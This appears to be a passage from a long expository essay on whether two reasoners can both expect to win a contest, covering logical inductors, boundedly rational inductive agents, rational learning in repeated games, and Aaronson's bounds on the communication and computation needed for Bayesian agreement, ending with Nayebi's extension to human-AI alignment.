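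The average may fail to converge when the games depend on each other, even if the prices are sensible. Suppose the list comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the positions in a block depend on the same difficult line of play, so White wins either all of them or none. If no quick method predicts the blocks, the price of each position approaches 50 cents, as it should. But if White wins the whole block of 1,000, it has won at least 90% of the first 1,111 positions, and if it loses the next 10,000, its win rate falls to 10% or less. An observer who applied the averaging test at either point would think the inductor badly miscalibrated.

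The average is certain to converge to zero if the weighting includes only positions that the solver settles before the inductor has to price the next included position. Positions 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 meet this condition, since the solver settles position 2 on day 4, position 4 on day 16, and position 16 on day 65,536. But these positions quickly become very far apart, and the next position number has nearly 20,000 digits.

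This result covers errors that favour one side, such as those of a player who always examines White's attacks first. An efficient trader could detect such a pattern in an inductor's prices and profit from it, so if the answers arrive soon enough, the average amount by which the inductor overestimates White's chances must approach zero.

### Trusting later estimates

If the deductive process uses a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, the inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own future prices. Its price for position n on day n approaches the price it expects to give on a later day, such as day 2n. So in the long run it won't give White a 60% chance today while expecting to raise this to 80% later. More thought may still change the estimate, but not in a direction the inductor can predict.

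Self-trust is a stronger property. Roughly, it means that the inductor's current probability that White wins position n, given that its later probability will be above 95%, is at least about 95%. The theorem uses a slightly blurred 95% threshold because some sentences refer to the inductor's own probabilities.

In a contest, one player's program can respond to another's predictions, so whether a prediction is correct can depend on the prediction itself. *Math for AI safety* suggests using logical induction to predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar program before any proof is available. Suppose the program wins game n exactly when the inductor's day-n price for a bet on that win is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the program would win and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the program would lose and traders would sell. The price therefore converges to 80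 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 it is on. A logically omniscient player couldn't assign a consistent probability, because certainty that the program would win would make it lose, and vice versa.

### Nothing is promised for the first game

All these guarantees concern what eventually happens. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on any finite number of days. It could therefore give White no chance in any position for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion. So the criterion doesn't determine what odds Anna and Ben should put on the position in front of them.

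There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, and calculate a day after which the price would always be within that margin of $1. You could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one on which the price is outside the margin. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its price converges to a limit below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory of this strength, so no program can calculate the day for every provable sentence and margin.

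The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test a single set of prices, it may have to consider every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, which for 100 sentences is 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. The inductor's lead over the proofs is measured in days, not computing steps, and the algorithm can use more computing power every day. On a list that takes the solver only 2^n steps for position n, the inductor might need more steps to price a position than the solver needs to settle it. But the theorems hold however fast the solver's search times grow, so on a hard enough list the inductor would be ahead in computing steps too.

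Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of predicting sequences, which no computer can run but which uses the same basic idea as practical methods that combine forecasts from many predictors. They suggest that a version with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices might work in a limited domain, and leave this for others to test.

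### Other ways to set the odds

Earlier researchers proposed requirements that turned out to be incompatible. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined the coherence condition that logical inductors satisfy in the limit. He also proposed that a reasoner's probability for a general claim should approach one as the reasoner checks more and more individual cases. Marcus Hutter and colleagues supported this requirement in 2013 and defined probabilities for logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable process can approximate those probabilities. More generally, no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's requirement and be coherent in the limit.

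Logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's requirement. If "White wins every rook-up position on the list" is true but the solver's theory can't prove it, the probability that White wins each individual position approaches 1, but the probability of the general claim converges to something lower. This probably matters little to players, who bet on particular games. Demski had already found a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities are coherent in the limit, so the main advance of logical induction is that its probabilities become reasonable before the proofs are found.

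A logical inductor can't decide which position to think about or whether to take a bet. Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing its advice. The agent can keep rejecting that advice only if the total shortfall between the promised and actual rewards in those tests grows without limit.

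Suppose that on each day n the agent can take either a sure payment of x dollars, where x varies daily, or a ticket that pays $1 if White wins position n. White wins a pseudorandom 60% of the positions. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 59 cents. Its promises hold up on average in tests, so the agent can't reject it forever and must eventually estimate at least 59 cents. Another hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 60 cents and x dollars, and since it can't keep overestimating, it has to earn that much on average. In the long run, it can do this only by almost always taking the ticket when x is below 0.60 and the payment when x is above it. Oesterheld and Demski add that no theory can determine in practice what odds to accept on a single question like Goldbach's conjecture,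 an unproved claim about prime numbers.

Another approach tries to estimate the answer from arguments about the question itself. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts this with logical induction, which gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The paper builds on a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are connected. Suppose White has three possible attacks, and a rough analysis gives each a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. If someone then points out that the attacks succeed or fail together, because all three depend on whether Black has a particular defence, the estimate falls to 50%. Unlike a logical inductor's estimate, this one doesn't depend on a record of earlier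 positions, so it could in principle apply to the first game two players ever play.

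## Can two logical inductors both expect to win?

When one logical inductor prices both sides of a long series of contests, its two prices approach a total of $1. If Anna uses one inductor and Ben uses another, her price for her own win and his price for his need not approach that total. This is because the logical induction criterion covers only traders who deal in a single market, and Carol, who sells tickets to both Anna and Ben, deals in two. If both inductors learn from the same solver and no contest can end in a draw, whether Anna and Ben can both expect to win depends on how many contests there are and when the results arrive.

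### A single contest

In a single contest, the criterion allows any excess. Anna's inductor could be certain on day 40 that White wins position 40 while Ben's is certain that Black does, which is an excess of 1. Both would still be logical inductors, because a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days.

If the solver eventually settles the contest, both inductors' prices converge to the true result, so the excess goes to zero. The criterion doesn't limit how long this takes, and either inductor could stay wrong for a while even after the solver has published the answer.

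The solver never settles some contests. Suppose Anna wins if a certain program ever stops and Ben wins if it runs forever. The program does run forever, but the solver's theory can't prove it. Ben has won, but the solver will never report this, and the excess can stay high permanently. We can show this by adding a trader to the standard algorithm for a logical inductor. The trader has $36 to spend and buys shares in "the program stops" whenever they cost less than 90 cents.

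1. If the price settled below 90 cents, the extra trader would eventually spend its $36 on at least 40 shares. In worlds where the program stops, which remain plausible forever, it would gain at least $4.
2. The other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so the combined trader would gain at least $2 in those worlds.
3. The algorithm chooses prices that hold the combined trader's gains to $1, so the price must settle at 90 cents or more.

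The result is still a logical inductor, because the extra trader's losses are limited too. If Anna uses this inductor, and Ben uses one with an extra trader that bets the other way, each gives their own side at least a 90% chance in the limit, so the excess never falls below 0.8 for long. A richer extra trader could push the excess closer to 1, but the excess can't settle at 1, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an undecidable sentence never converges to $0 or $1. If the price kept falling towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, and so on, and its possible gains would be unlimited.

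Each inductor's limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so the two in effect have different priors about questions the theory leaves open. Aumann's theorem therefore doesn't apply to them. This problem doesn't arise in chess and other games of limited length, since a long enough search always finds the winner.

### A long series of contests

Two logical inductors can't both keep expecting to win, on average, in a series where results arrive in time. As in the averaging test, the average excess is Anna's average error plus Ben's, where a player's error is the price of their own win minus the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). If results arrive in time, each inductor's average error tends to zero, so the average excess does too.

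This conclusion requires that the series never end and that a program can write down each contest quickly. The theory must settle every contest, and a fast program must be able to work out each result before the inductors have to price the next contest. The choice of contests may depend continuously on an inductor's own prices, but the theorem doesn't cover choices that depend on another inductor's prices.

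The last condition matters if Anna and Ben play only when both are confident. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes an infinite sequence of sentences on which one inductor's prices approach 50 cents. A second inductor, built to withstand traders with more computing time, has prices that approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. Suppose Anna uses the first inductor and Ben the second, and each wins half the contests. When Anna is going to win, she puts her chances at 50% and Ben puts his at 0%, so the excess is −0.5. When Ben is going to win, she still says 50% but he says 100%, so the excess is 0.5. The excess averages zero, although it is never close to zero in any single contest. But if they play only when both put their own chances at 40% or more, Ben wins every game and the average excess is 0.5. Anna's inductor hasn't broken any guarantee, because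 her traders don't have the computing time to predict which games Ben will accept.

If results arrive late, each inductor's average error still comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but the two may do so at different times. Anna's average error could be zero whenever Ben's is 0.2, and vice versa, so this guarantee alone doesn't rule out an average excess that stays at 0.2.

Late results are sometimes harmless. In the list of positions that came in ever larger blocks, White won all or none of the positions in each block. If Anna always has White, Ben always has Black, and neither inductor can predict the blocks, both prices approach 50 cents and the excess approaches zero in every contest. After White wins a huge block, Anna seems to have badly underestimated her chances and Ben seems to have overestimated his by the same amount, so the two errors cancel.

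If results never arrive, the average excess can stay high. In a series where every contest depends on whether the same program stops, the average excess for the two inductors with extra traders would stay at about 0.8 or more forever.

### Would it help to see each other's prices?

There appears to be no published agreement theorem for logical inductors. Such a theorem would need conditions, because in the example of the program that never stops, Anna and Ben could watch each other's prices forever and still disagree without either inductor being exploitable.

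For contests with timely results, seeing the other side's prices could help, but only if the traders can use them. In Garrabrant and colleagues' definition, a trader's orders depend on the date and on prices in its own market. Anna's inductor could learn from Ben's only if we widened the definition so that her traders could read his prices as well. (The paper mentions a similar extension, in which the market receives one random bit a day, but doesn't develop it.)

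With this change, Anna could no longer stay at 50% in the series where Ben always knows the winner. A trader in her market could buy shares in her win whenever Ben gave her nearly a 100% chance and sell them whenever he gave her almost none, gaining about 50 cents a share. To prevent this, her prices would have to move to his. More generally, her inductor would have to be unbiased over the contests in which Ben had just said, for example, 70%. This requirement is close to a condition called conversation calibration. But it would constrain her only over an endless series, so she and Ben could still disagree about the next game.

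They can't safely settle their differences by averaging their prices, either. In the same series, the average approaches 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader who bought the sentences priced near 75 cents and sold those priced near 25 would gain about 25 cents a share, so the averaged prices don't form a logical inductor.

### From predicting a contest to playing in it

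So far, Anna and Ben have only predicted contests. If they also play, each player's move can depend on a prediction of the other's. In the coin game, where Anna wins if the two coins match, she will show heads if she predicts that Ben will. If Ben predicts her move, he will show tails, and her prediction will be wrong.

If both players choose the best reply to their own predictions, their expected winnings never add up to less than the total available. Suppose Anna thinks Ben will show heads with probability 60%. She shows heads and expects to win 60% of the time. If Ben thinks she will show heads with probability 70%, he shows tails and expects to win 70% of the time. These probabilities add up to 1.3, an excess of 0.3. The excess can't be negative, because a player who chooses the best reply to any prediction expects to win at least half the time. The same is true in every zero-sum game,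 because such a player expects to get at least the value of the game. In the dice game, negative excesses cancelled the positive ones, but here no excess is negative. The average excess can therefore be zero only if both players nearly always expect to get just the value of the game.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that even perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other. In its example, two people play the coin game every day for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other values the prizes they could win. The formal version adds a small random amount to each payoff of a zero-sum game once, before play begins, so the game is only approximately zero-sum.

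If both players are sure what they will do, they can't both be predicting well, so at least one must choose at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both moves look exactly equally good. Suppose Ben's experience leads him to give Anna a 12.7% chance of showing heads. He would choose at random only if his values for the prizes made his two moves exactly equal at 12.7%, and the chance of this is zero. He can't adjust the prediction to fit, because it depends only on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given day.

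This argument covers players who care only about today's game. Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with players who also care about the future, but one step of it helps show whether both players can expect to win. If both predict well over a long enough stretch, the payoffs they expect are close to their true average payoffs, which add up to nearly zero. Each can secure nearly zero by tossing a fair coin, so neither can expect to gain much. If both expect a clear gain, at least one is predicting badly.

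Their theorem applies when every equilibrium of the original game gives each move some chance and the random changes to the payoffs are small enough. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's predictions doesn't go to zero. Play also fails to approach equilibrium, although an observer who only counted heads and tails might still find equilibrium frequencies. The result requires perfectly rational players. If they ignored tiny differences between payoffs, both could keep tossing fair coins, and each would predict the other correctly.

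Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Foster and Young discuss John Nachbar's reply that this condition is very hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses moves by tossing a weighted coin, and each tries to learn the weight of the other's coin. Each will then nearly always have a definite best move, so neither tosses a coin, and each has ruled out the strategy the other is actually using.

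Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this difficulty in 2015 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. No computer can fully implement one. The oracle reports whether a program's probability of showing heads is above or below 50%, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 50%. Anna's program uses the oracle to predict Ben's and match it, while Ben's uses it to predict Anna's and differ. The oracle can answer consistently only by choosing at random with equal odds, so both programs show heads half the time and each player correctly expects to win half the games. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply, because these players examine each other's programs instead of learning only from past moves.

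### When one inductor can simulate the other

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* argues that two inductors of similar strength, playing the same game repeatedly, will approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player could gain by replacing every instance of one move with another. In a zero-sum game, this gives each player exactly their value of the game. Anna does at least as well as if she always made the best reply to Ben's overall mix of moves, which earns her at least her value. The same is true of Ben, and the two values add up to the whole prize, so neither can get more. The argument assumes "no subjective dependencies", and a commenter on the post asks whether anyone has proved this in a non-trivial case.

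The argument fails if Ben's inductor is strong enough to simulate Anna's. Suppose Anna shows heads if her price for "Ben shows heads in round n" is above 50 cents, and tails otherwise. Ben works out her move, shows the opposite side and wins every round. The sentence about Ben is therefore true exactly when Anna's price for it is 50 cents or less, so the price converges to 50 cents, just as the price in the earlier example of a program that responded to predictions converged to 80 cents. If Anna judges her chances by this price, she will always expect to win about half the rounds. Ben expects to win all of them, so the excess stays close to 0.5.

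This error comes from Anna calculating her chance of winning with each move as if Ben's choice didn't depend on hers, not from her inductor. If she used the inductor to price "Anna wins round n", the price would go to zero, because that sentence is false in every round and a program can write it down quickly.

### Agents that estimate their own rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer reject choosing the option with the highest expected reward under an inductor's probabilities, because it is hard to judge options the agent doesn't take. Their alternative, the boundedly rational inductive agent, estimates the reward of the option it chooses. It must not overestimate on average in the long run, and it can keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward only if tests keep justifying the rejection.

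An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the move, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances that shrink over time but add up to infinity, so even one that has run out of wealth can eventually bid again.

Suppose each round pays $1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The rewards add up to $1, so in the long run the two agents' average estimates can't keep adding up to more than $1. An agent in Anna's position, losing every round to a stronger Ben, would have to lower its average estimate to zero.

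At most one agent can have hypotheses that simulate the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent that considers every hypothesis within a given time limit can't run within that limit. Otherwise, one hypothesis could simulate the agent, always recommend the move the agent won't choose, and promise $1, so the agent would never test it. So if Ben's hypotheses have at least as much time as Anna's, his agent is too slow for her hypotheses to simulate.

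### What the folk theorem allows

The ban on overestimating keeps the two agents' estimates from adding up to too much, but neither it nor the testing rule makes them play well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a two-part folk theorem about the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed move. If a pattern of joint play gives each player more than this amount, some pair of these agents will play in a pattern as close to it as we like. And if the agents consider at least the simplest hypotheses, each earns at least this amount on average in the long run.

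In the coin game, no fixed move guarantees a player any wins, because the opponent can always beat it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Anna winning 99% of the rounds forever, even though Ben could win half of them by choosing his moves with a coin toss.

The proof shows how Ben can get stuck. In most rounds, the two agents follow the pattern that favours Anna. In a few others, Ben tests hypotheses that predict he can do better, but Anna always shows whichever side he is testing. He wins nothing in these tests, so he is entitled to reject the hypotheses. His low estimate of his own chances is accurate, but only because he tests the alternatives in the wrong rounds.

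In other games, the range is narrower. The table gives Anna's chance of winning.

| | Ben plays left | Ben plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays up | 70% | 40% |
| Anna plays down | 30% | 60% |

Anna can guarantee herself 40% with the fixed move up, and Ben can guarantee himself 40% with the fixed move right. The folk theorem therefore allows Anna any long-run rate of winning between 40% and 60%, although the value of the game is 50%. In chess, if each move in the table is a complete plan of play, a fixed plan is enough to guarantee the value of the game. Two of these agents must therefore earn exactly that value in the long run, though testing the plans would take them an impractically long time.

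Oesterheld and colleagues value the folk theorem because it lets agents learn to cooperate in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if they both cooperate but each is tempted not to. In a zero-sum game, the players gain nothing by cooperating, so the theorem only allows results that one of them could have improved on. A rule requiring agents to randomise would prevent such results in the coin game, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomising.

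Ben can escape without such a rule if one of his options is to toss a coin that Anna can't predict. Tossing it is a lottery worth 50 cents on average, and these agents learn to earn at least the average value of such a lottery, even if the lottery is pseudorandom. If Anna has the same option, each must win half the rounds in the long run. But if Ben's coin is pseudorandom and Anna has enough computing power to predict it, she can still win every time he uses it.

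## How much talk and how much computation does agreement take?

Aumann's theorem applies to ideal players with a common prior once their estimates are common knowledge. In 1982 the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that players can reach that point by taking turns to announce their current estimates, each revising after hearing the other. If there are finitely many possible states, their estimates become equal after a finite number of announcements. Aaronson calls this procedure the standard protocol. In *The Complexity of Agreement* he worked out how many announcements the players need to come close to agreement and how much computing they have to do.

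### Convincing someone by repeating yourself

Suppose a machine draws a whole number from 1 to 9 at random. Ben wins if it is 3, 4 or 5, and Anna wins otherwise. Anna learns only whether the number is above 3, and Ben learns only whether it is above 5. The machine draws a 1. Anna knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she puts her chance of winning at 2/3. Ben knows that it is at most 5, so he puts his own chance at 3/5. Both expect to win, and the excess is 4/15. The conversation then goes as follows.

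1. Anna announces 2/3. She would have announced the same if the number were above 3, because she wins with four of those six numbers. Ben learns nothing.
2. Ben announces that his own chance is 3/5. If the number were above 5, he would know he had lost, so it is now common knowledge that the number is at most 5.
3. Anna announces 2/3 again. If the number were 4 or 5, she would now know that she had lost. Ben concludes that it is 1, 2 or 3, and lowers his own chance to 1/3.

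Their estimates now match, although Anna never changed hers. In general, the conversation can make progress as long as an announcement could still rule out a state that the listener considers possible. There are only finitely many states, so this progress must end. Once no announcement could rule out anything more, the estimates are common knowledge and must be equal.

### A limit on the number of announcements

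If each player's private information is a string of n bits, the players may have to exchange all 2n bits before their estimates match exactly, so Aaronson uses approximate agreement instead. Let E_A be Anna's estimate of her own chance of winning, and E_B be Ben's estimate of Anna's chance, which is one minus his estimate of his own. The excess is then E_A − E_B. The players (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 1/4, for example, the excess must lie between −1/4 and 1/4 with probability at least 3/4.

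Aaronson proved that the standard protocol reaches (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) announcements. With ε = δ = 1/4, the limit is 64. The proof tracks the players' mean squared estimates, the averages of E_A² and E_B² over all states, weighted by the prior.

1. Suppose Anna has just announced an estimate of a. Over all the states in which she would have announced a at this point, her chance of winning averages a. Ben now knows her announcement as well as his own information, so his new estimates over those states also average a.
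2. If some numbers average a, the average of their squares is a² plus their average squared distance from a. Ben's mean squared estimate is therefore higher than Anna's by the mean squared gap between their estimates.
3. If they don't yet (ε, δ)-agree, the gap is above ε with a probability of more than δ. The mean squared gap is then more than δε².
4. The same argument applies when Ben speaks and Anna listens. Each announcement that fails to bring agreement therefore raises the listener's mean squared estimate more than δε² above the speaker's. No estimate is above 1, so the mean square can't pass 1, and this can't happen 1/(δε²) times.

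In the nine-number game, Anna's mean squared estimate starts at 0.44. Ben's is 0.53 after her first announcement, and hers is 0.59 after his reply. After she repeats herself, his is also 0.59, and the rise stops because they agree.

A more careful count makes the limit four times lower. If Anna's overall chance of winning is p, the mean square starts at p² or higher and never exceeds p. It can therefore rise by no more than p − p², which is at most 1/4, so 16 announcements are enough when ε = δ = 1/4.

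Neither limit depends on n, so the same limits apply whether each player knows ten relevant facts or a million. But step 1 also shows how little these players resemble ordinary people. Aaronson imagines two people discussing whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than a polite move up to 10% or 15%.

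The probability of 1 − δ comes from the shared prior, so it describes what both players expect before they start talking. In an unlucky state, or if their prior is badly wrong about the world, they could talk for much longer. Aaronson conjectures that in some games, any protocol that brings the players within ε in every state requires them to exchange a number of bits proportional to n. He requires only that they come close at some point in the conversation, and in contrived games, a later announcement can drive them apart again.

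### Two bits at a time

An estimate is a real number, so its digits could carry an unlimited amount of information. To show that the result doesn't depend on this, Aaronson designed a version in which every message takes only two bits. Anna and Ben imagine an onlooker, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no private information. Both can work out Charlie's current estimate. The speaker says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

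If Anna and Ben are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from Charlie. If that player speaks next, the message moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4, which raises the estimate's mean square. If the other player speaks next, the gap either remains until the following message or closes because someone's estimate has moved a lot, which also raises a mean square. The number of messages is again at most a constant divided by δε². Aaronson's proof gives a constant of 3,072, which he didn't try to make small. With ε = δ = 1/4, that allows 196,608 messages, or about 49 kilobytes.

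### How short could the conversation be?

Aaronson's lower bound is far below the standard protocol's upper limit. Suppose Anna and Ben each hold a random n-bit number, and Anna's chance of winning is proportional to their sum. Each must learn the other's approximate number before they can agree, so each must send about log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits. With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/4, that is about 8 bits from each player, compared with an upper limit of 4 million announcements. Aaronson left open whether any game requires a number of bits that grows like 1/ε or 1/ε², whatever protocol the players use.

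He did find games in which the standard protocol itself takes nearly 1/ε² announcements. Anna and Ben each hold a row of random signs, plus or minus. Anna's chance of winning starts at 1/2. Her first sign raises or lowers it by 2ε, and so does each product of one of her signs with a neighbouring sign of Ben's. At first only Anna knows her first sign, so the players' estimates are 2ε apart. Her announcement reveals that sign, but only Ben knows its product with his own first sign, so they are 2ε apart again. His reply closes this gap and opens another in the same way, and so on to the end of both rows. The rows have to be short enough that the chance rarely leaves the range from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, they can still be long enough for about 1,900 announcements.

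Aaronson proposed a noisier alternative for this game, the attenuated protocol, which uses only two messages. Each player sends their first few signs together (about a dozen if δ = 1/2), but each sign may be replaced by a coin toss, with a probability that rises steadily along the row. Because the signs become less reliable gradually, the protocol should leave a dozen much smaller gaps, which mostly cancel, instead of the 2ε gap left when a conversation stops suddenly.

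His proof has a gap, however, because it assumes the signs each player receives are correct, but the coin tosses make some of them wrong. With a dozen signs each and these errors included, the players typically end up about 5ε apart, further than before they spoke. The two-message result therefore needs a different proof, and perhaps a different protocol. The example still shows that the standard protocol can be slow.

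### Agreeing without learning much

Players can also agree before they have shared what they know. In the coin game, where Anna wins if two coins match, each player sees only their own coin and puts Anna's chance at one half. They already agree, so they have nothing more to say, although together they know enough to name the winner.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reward players who want the same thing can lose by agreeing too soon. In its games, Alice and Bob each make a private observation and talk, and then a third person picks an action that earns everyone the same reward, of at most 1. In some games, 20 bits of well-chosen conversation would be enough for the best possible decision, but Alice and Bob agree at once on an action that earns only about 0.001.

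They also considered lasting agreement, in which the agreed action would never change however long the players kept talking. Lasting agreement guarantees at least a small reward, but the number of rounds it takes can be proportional to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, it can take on the order of a million rounds, although either player could state their observation in 20 bits. These results concern agreement about the best action rather than about a probability, so they don't contradict Aaronson's limit. But they show that his brief, approximate agreement is a weak goal if the players have a decision to make, such as whether to settle a lawsuit.

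### Simulating a perfect reasoner

Even a short conversation is useless if the players need billions of years to average over all possible states before each announcement. Hanson's theorem about average errors doesn't give bounded players a way to reach agreement.

Anna and Ben could agree immediately by ignoring their evidence and both announcing 1/3. To rule out such trivial agreement, Aaronson asks bounded players to imitate perfect Bayesians. A referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state and a transcript of the conversation, and tries to tell whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians or imitators. The imitation succeeds if the referee can do little better than chance.

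Aaronson assumes that both players can run two subroutines:

- **Evaluation.** Given a complete description of a state, the player can calculate Anna's chance of winning in it.
- **Sampling.** Given what either player knows at the start, the player can draw a random state that fits this knowledge, with the correct probabilities. Anna can do this for Ben's possible knowledge as well as for her own.

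He measures the cost of a conversation by the number of times the players call these subroutines.

Bounded players can't imitate the two-bit protocol. Anna is supposed to say "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, but it may lie almost exactly on that threshold. If it is one millionth away, she needs on the order of a trillion random samples to find out which side it is on, and in some games the distance shrinks exponentially as n grows. A referee who knew her exact estimate would notice when she chose the wrong word.

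To remove the thresholds, Aaronson has even the perfect players add noise. In his smoothed protocol, Anna rounds her estimate and adds a random error of at most about ε/40 in either direction. The probability of an error falls linearly with its size. An announcement of 0.620 could then have come from an estimate of 0.619 or 0.621, so a small sampling error barely changes how likely Anna is to announce any particular number. Perfect players who add this noise still (ε, δ)-agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

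The imitators use sampling trees to calculate their estimates. Before the conversation starts, Anna draws K random states that fit what she knows. For each of these, she works out what Ben would know and draws K states that fit that. For each of those, she draws K states that fit what she would know, and so on, with one level for each message in the conversation. Her first estimate is her average chance of winning across the first-level states. When Ben replies, she uses the deeper levels to work out how likely he would have been to send that reply in each first-level state. She then gives more weight to the states where his reply was more likely and averages again.

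If the conversation has R messages, the tree contains about K^R samples. K also has to be very large, because most samples fit the messages badly and the errors at each level feed into the level above. Aaronson's proof uses K of about (11/w)^(R²), where w is the largest error that the noise can add. The total number of calls doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), apart from a logarithmic factor. For ε = δ = 1/2, the conversation has at most 16 messages, and Aaronson puts the number of calls at more than 2^36,864, which has over 11,000 digits.

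### Is computation really no barrier?

Aaronson concludes that computing time is not a fundamental barrier to agreement, and he gives two explanations for the enormous figure. One is that the first efficient algorithm for a problem is often impractical, with a running time of n^40, say, but researchers can usually improve it. He conjectures that here they could reduce 1/(δ³ε⁶) to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). The other is that his assumptions are cautious. His players can sample from what they knew at the start, but not from the states that remain possible after several messages, so they have to draw a huge number of samples and give almost all of them very little weight. Real people can probably do better because they have had conversations before.

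The hoped-for improvement would help only with rough agreement. If the number of calls were 2^(1/(δε²)), the players would need 256 for ε = δ = 1/2, about 18 billion billion for ε = δ = 1/4, and 2^1,000 for ε = δ = 1/10. Aaronson's formula gives roughly 2^23,000,000 calls for ε = δ = 1/4. But agreement within 1/2 is of very little use in a contest. When Anna and Ben each put their own chance at 70%, their estimates of Anna's chance are only 0.4 apart, so they meet that standard before they talk.

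The amount of computation doesn't depend on n, but this matters only when n is large. If the players can look up the prior probability of any state, they can go through all 2^(2n) pairs of n-bit strings and calculate everything exactly. For ε = δ = 1/2, this brute-force method takes fewer steps than the sampling trees unless each player knows more than about 18,000 bits. If they know less than that, they could also send each other everything they know.

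Aaronson's second defence is more promising, since a player who could sample directly from the states that fit the conversation so far would need a much smaller tree. But he set out to prove that players who can reason about the world before a conversation can also reason about each other during it. If the players must already be able to sample mid-conversation, he is assuming part of what he wanted to prove.

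The evaluation subroutine is a bigger problem for contests like chess, because when Anna and Ben disagree about a position, they lack a way to evaluate it. Aaronson allows the subroutine to be approximate, but it must get as close as the players like in a reasonable time, and nobody has a program that does this for difficult chess positions. His theorem therefore covers players who can't average over everything the other might know, but not players who can't work out what follows from what they both know.

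The sampling subroutine can fail too. Suppose Anna secretly picks two large prime numbers and shows Ben their product. Only one pair of primes fits what Ben knows, so he would have to factor the product to sample from his possible states. Aaronson argues that without the two subroutines, it is hard to see how the players could have estimated their chances even before talking. Perfect players couldn't have, but real players estimate their chances all the time with rules of thumb, and those are the estimates that lead both of them to expect to win.

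The huge figures are for one method, and a better one may exist, so none of this proves that agreement is hard to compute. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists as open questions when two people can agree in a computationally efficient way and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct.

Bedaywi and colleagues give a partial answer for players with shared interests. If a short conversation that leads to good decisions exists, their algorithm finds a fairly short one that does almost as well. Its running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of possible observations. This is practical when the possible observations fit in a table, but not when each is a string of 10,000 bits, because there are 2^10,000 such strings. The conversation it finds can also be exponentially longer than necessary. They prove that for perfect decisions, no efficient algorithm can avoid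 this extra length in general unless P equals NP.

### Many agents, many questions and no common prior

Nayebi (2025) used agreement theory to study how long AI systems and people would need to coordinate, and whether they could do the necessary computing, in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. A revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), has N agents, some of them human, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective, such as honesty or privacy, that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, for every task, each pair's expected scores lie within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. If each task were a separate game and the scores were Anna's chances of winning it, this would be Aaronson's definition applied to M games at once.

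Nayebi doesn't assume a common prior. In his procedure, the agents announce their expected scores until their beliefs fit some common prior, and then continue in much the same way as Aaronson's players. He calculates that the total number of messages is at most of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is for finding a common prior, and the second is for the conversation that follows. Nayebi takes the second from a theorem by Aaronson about groups of agents who pass messages along a network, but has δ²ε² in the denominator where Aaronson has δε². With Aaronson's version, the same steps give a second term of M²N⁵/(δε²). For two agents, one task and ε = δ = 1/4, this reduces it from 32,768 to 2,048.

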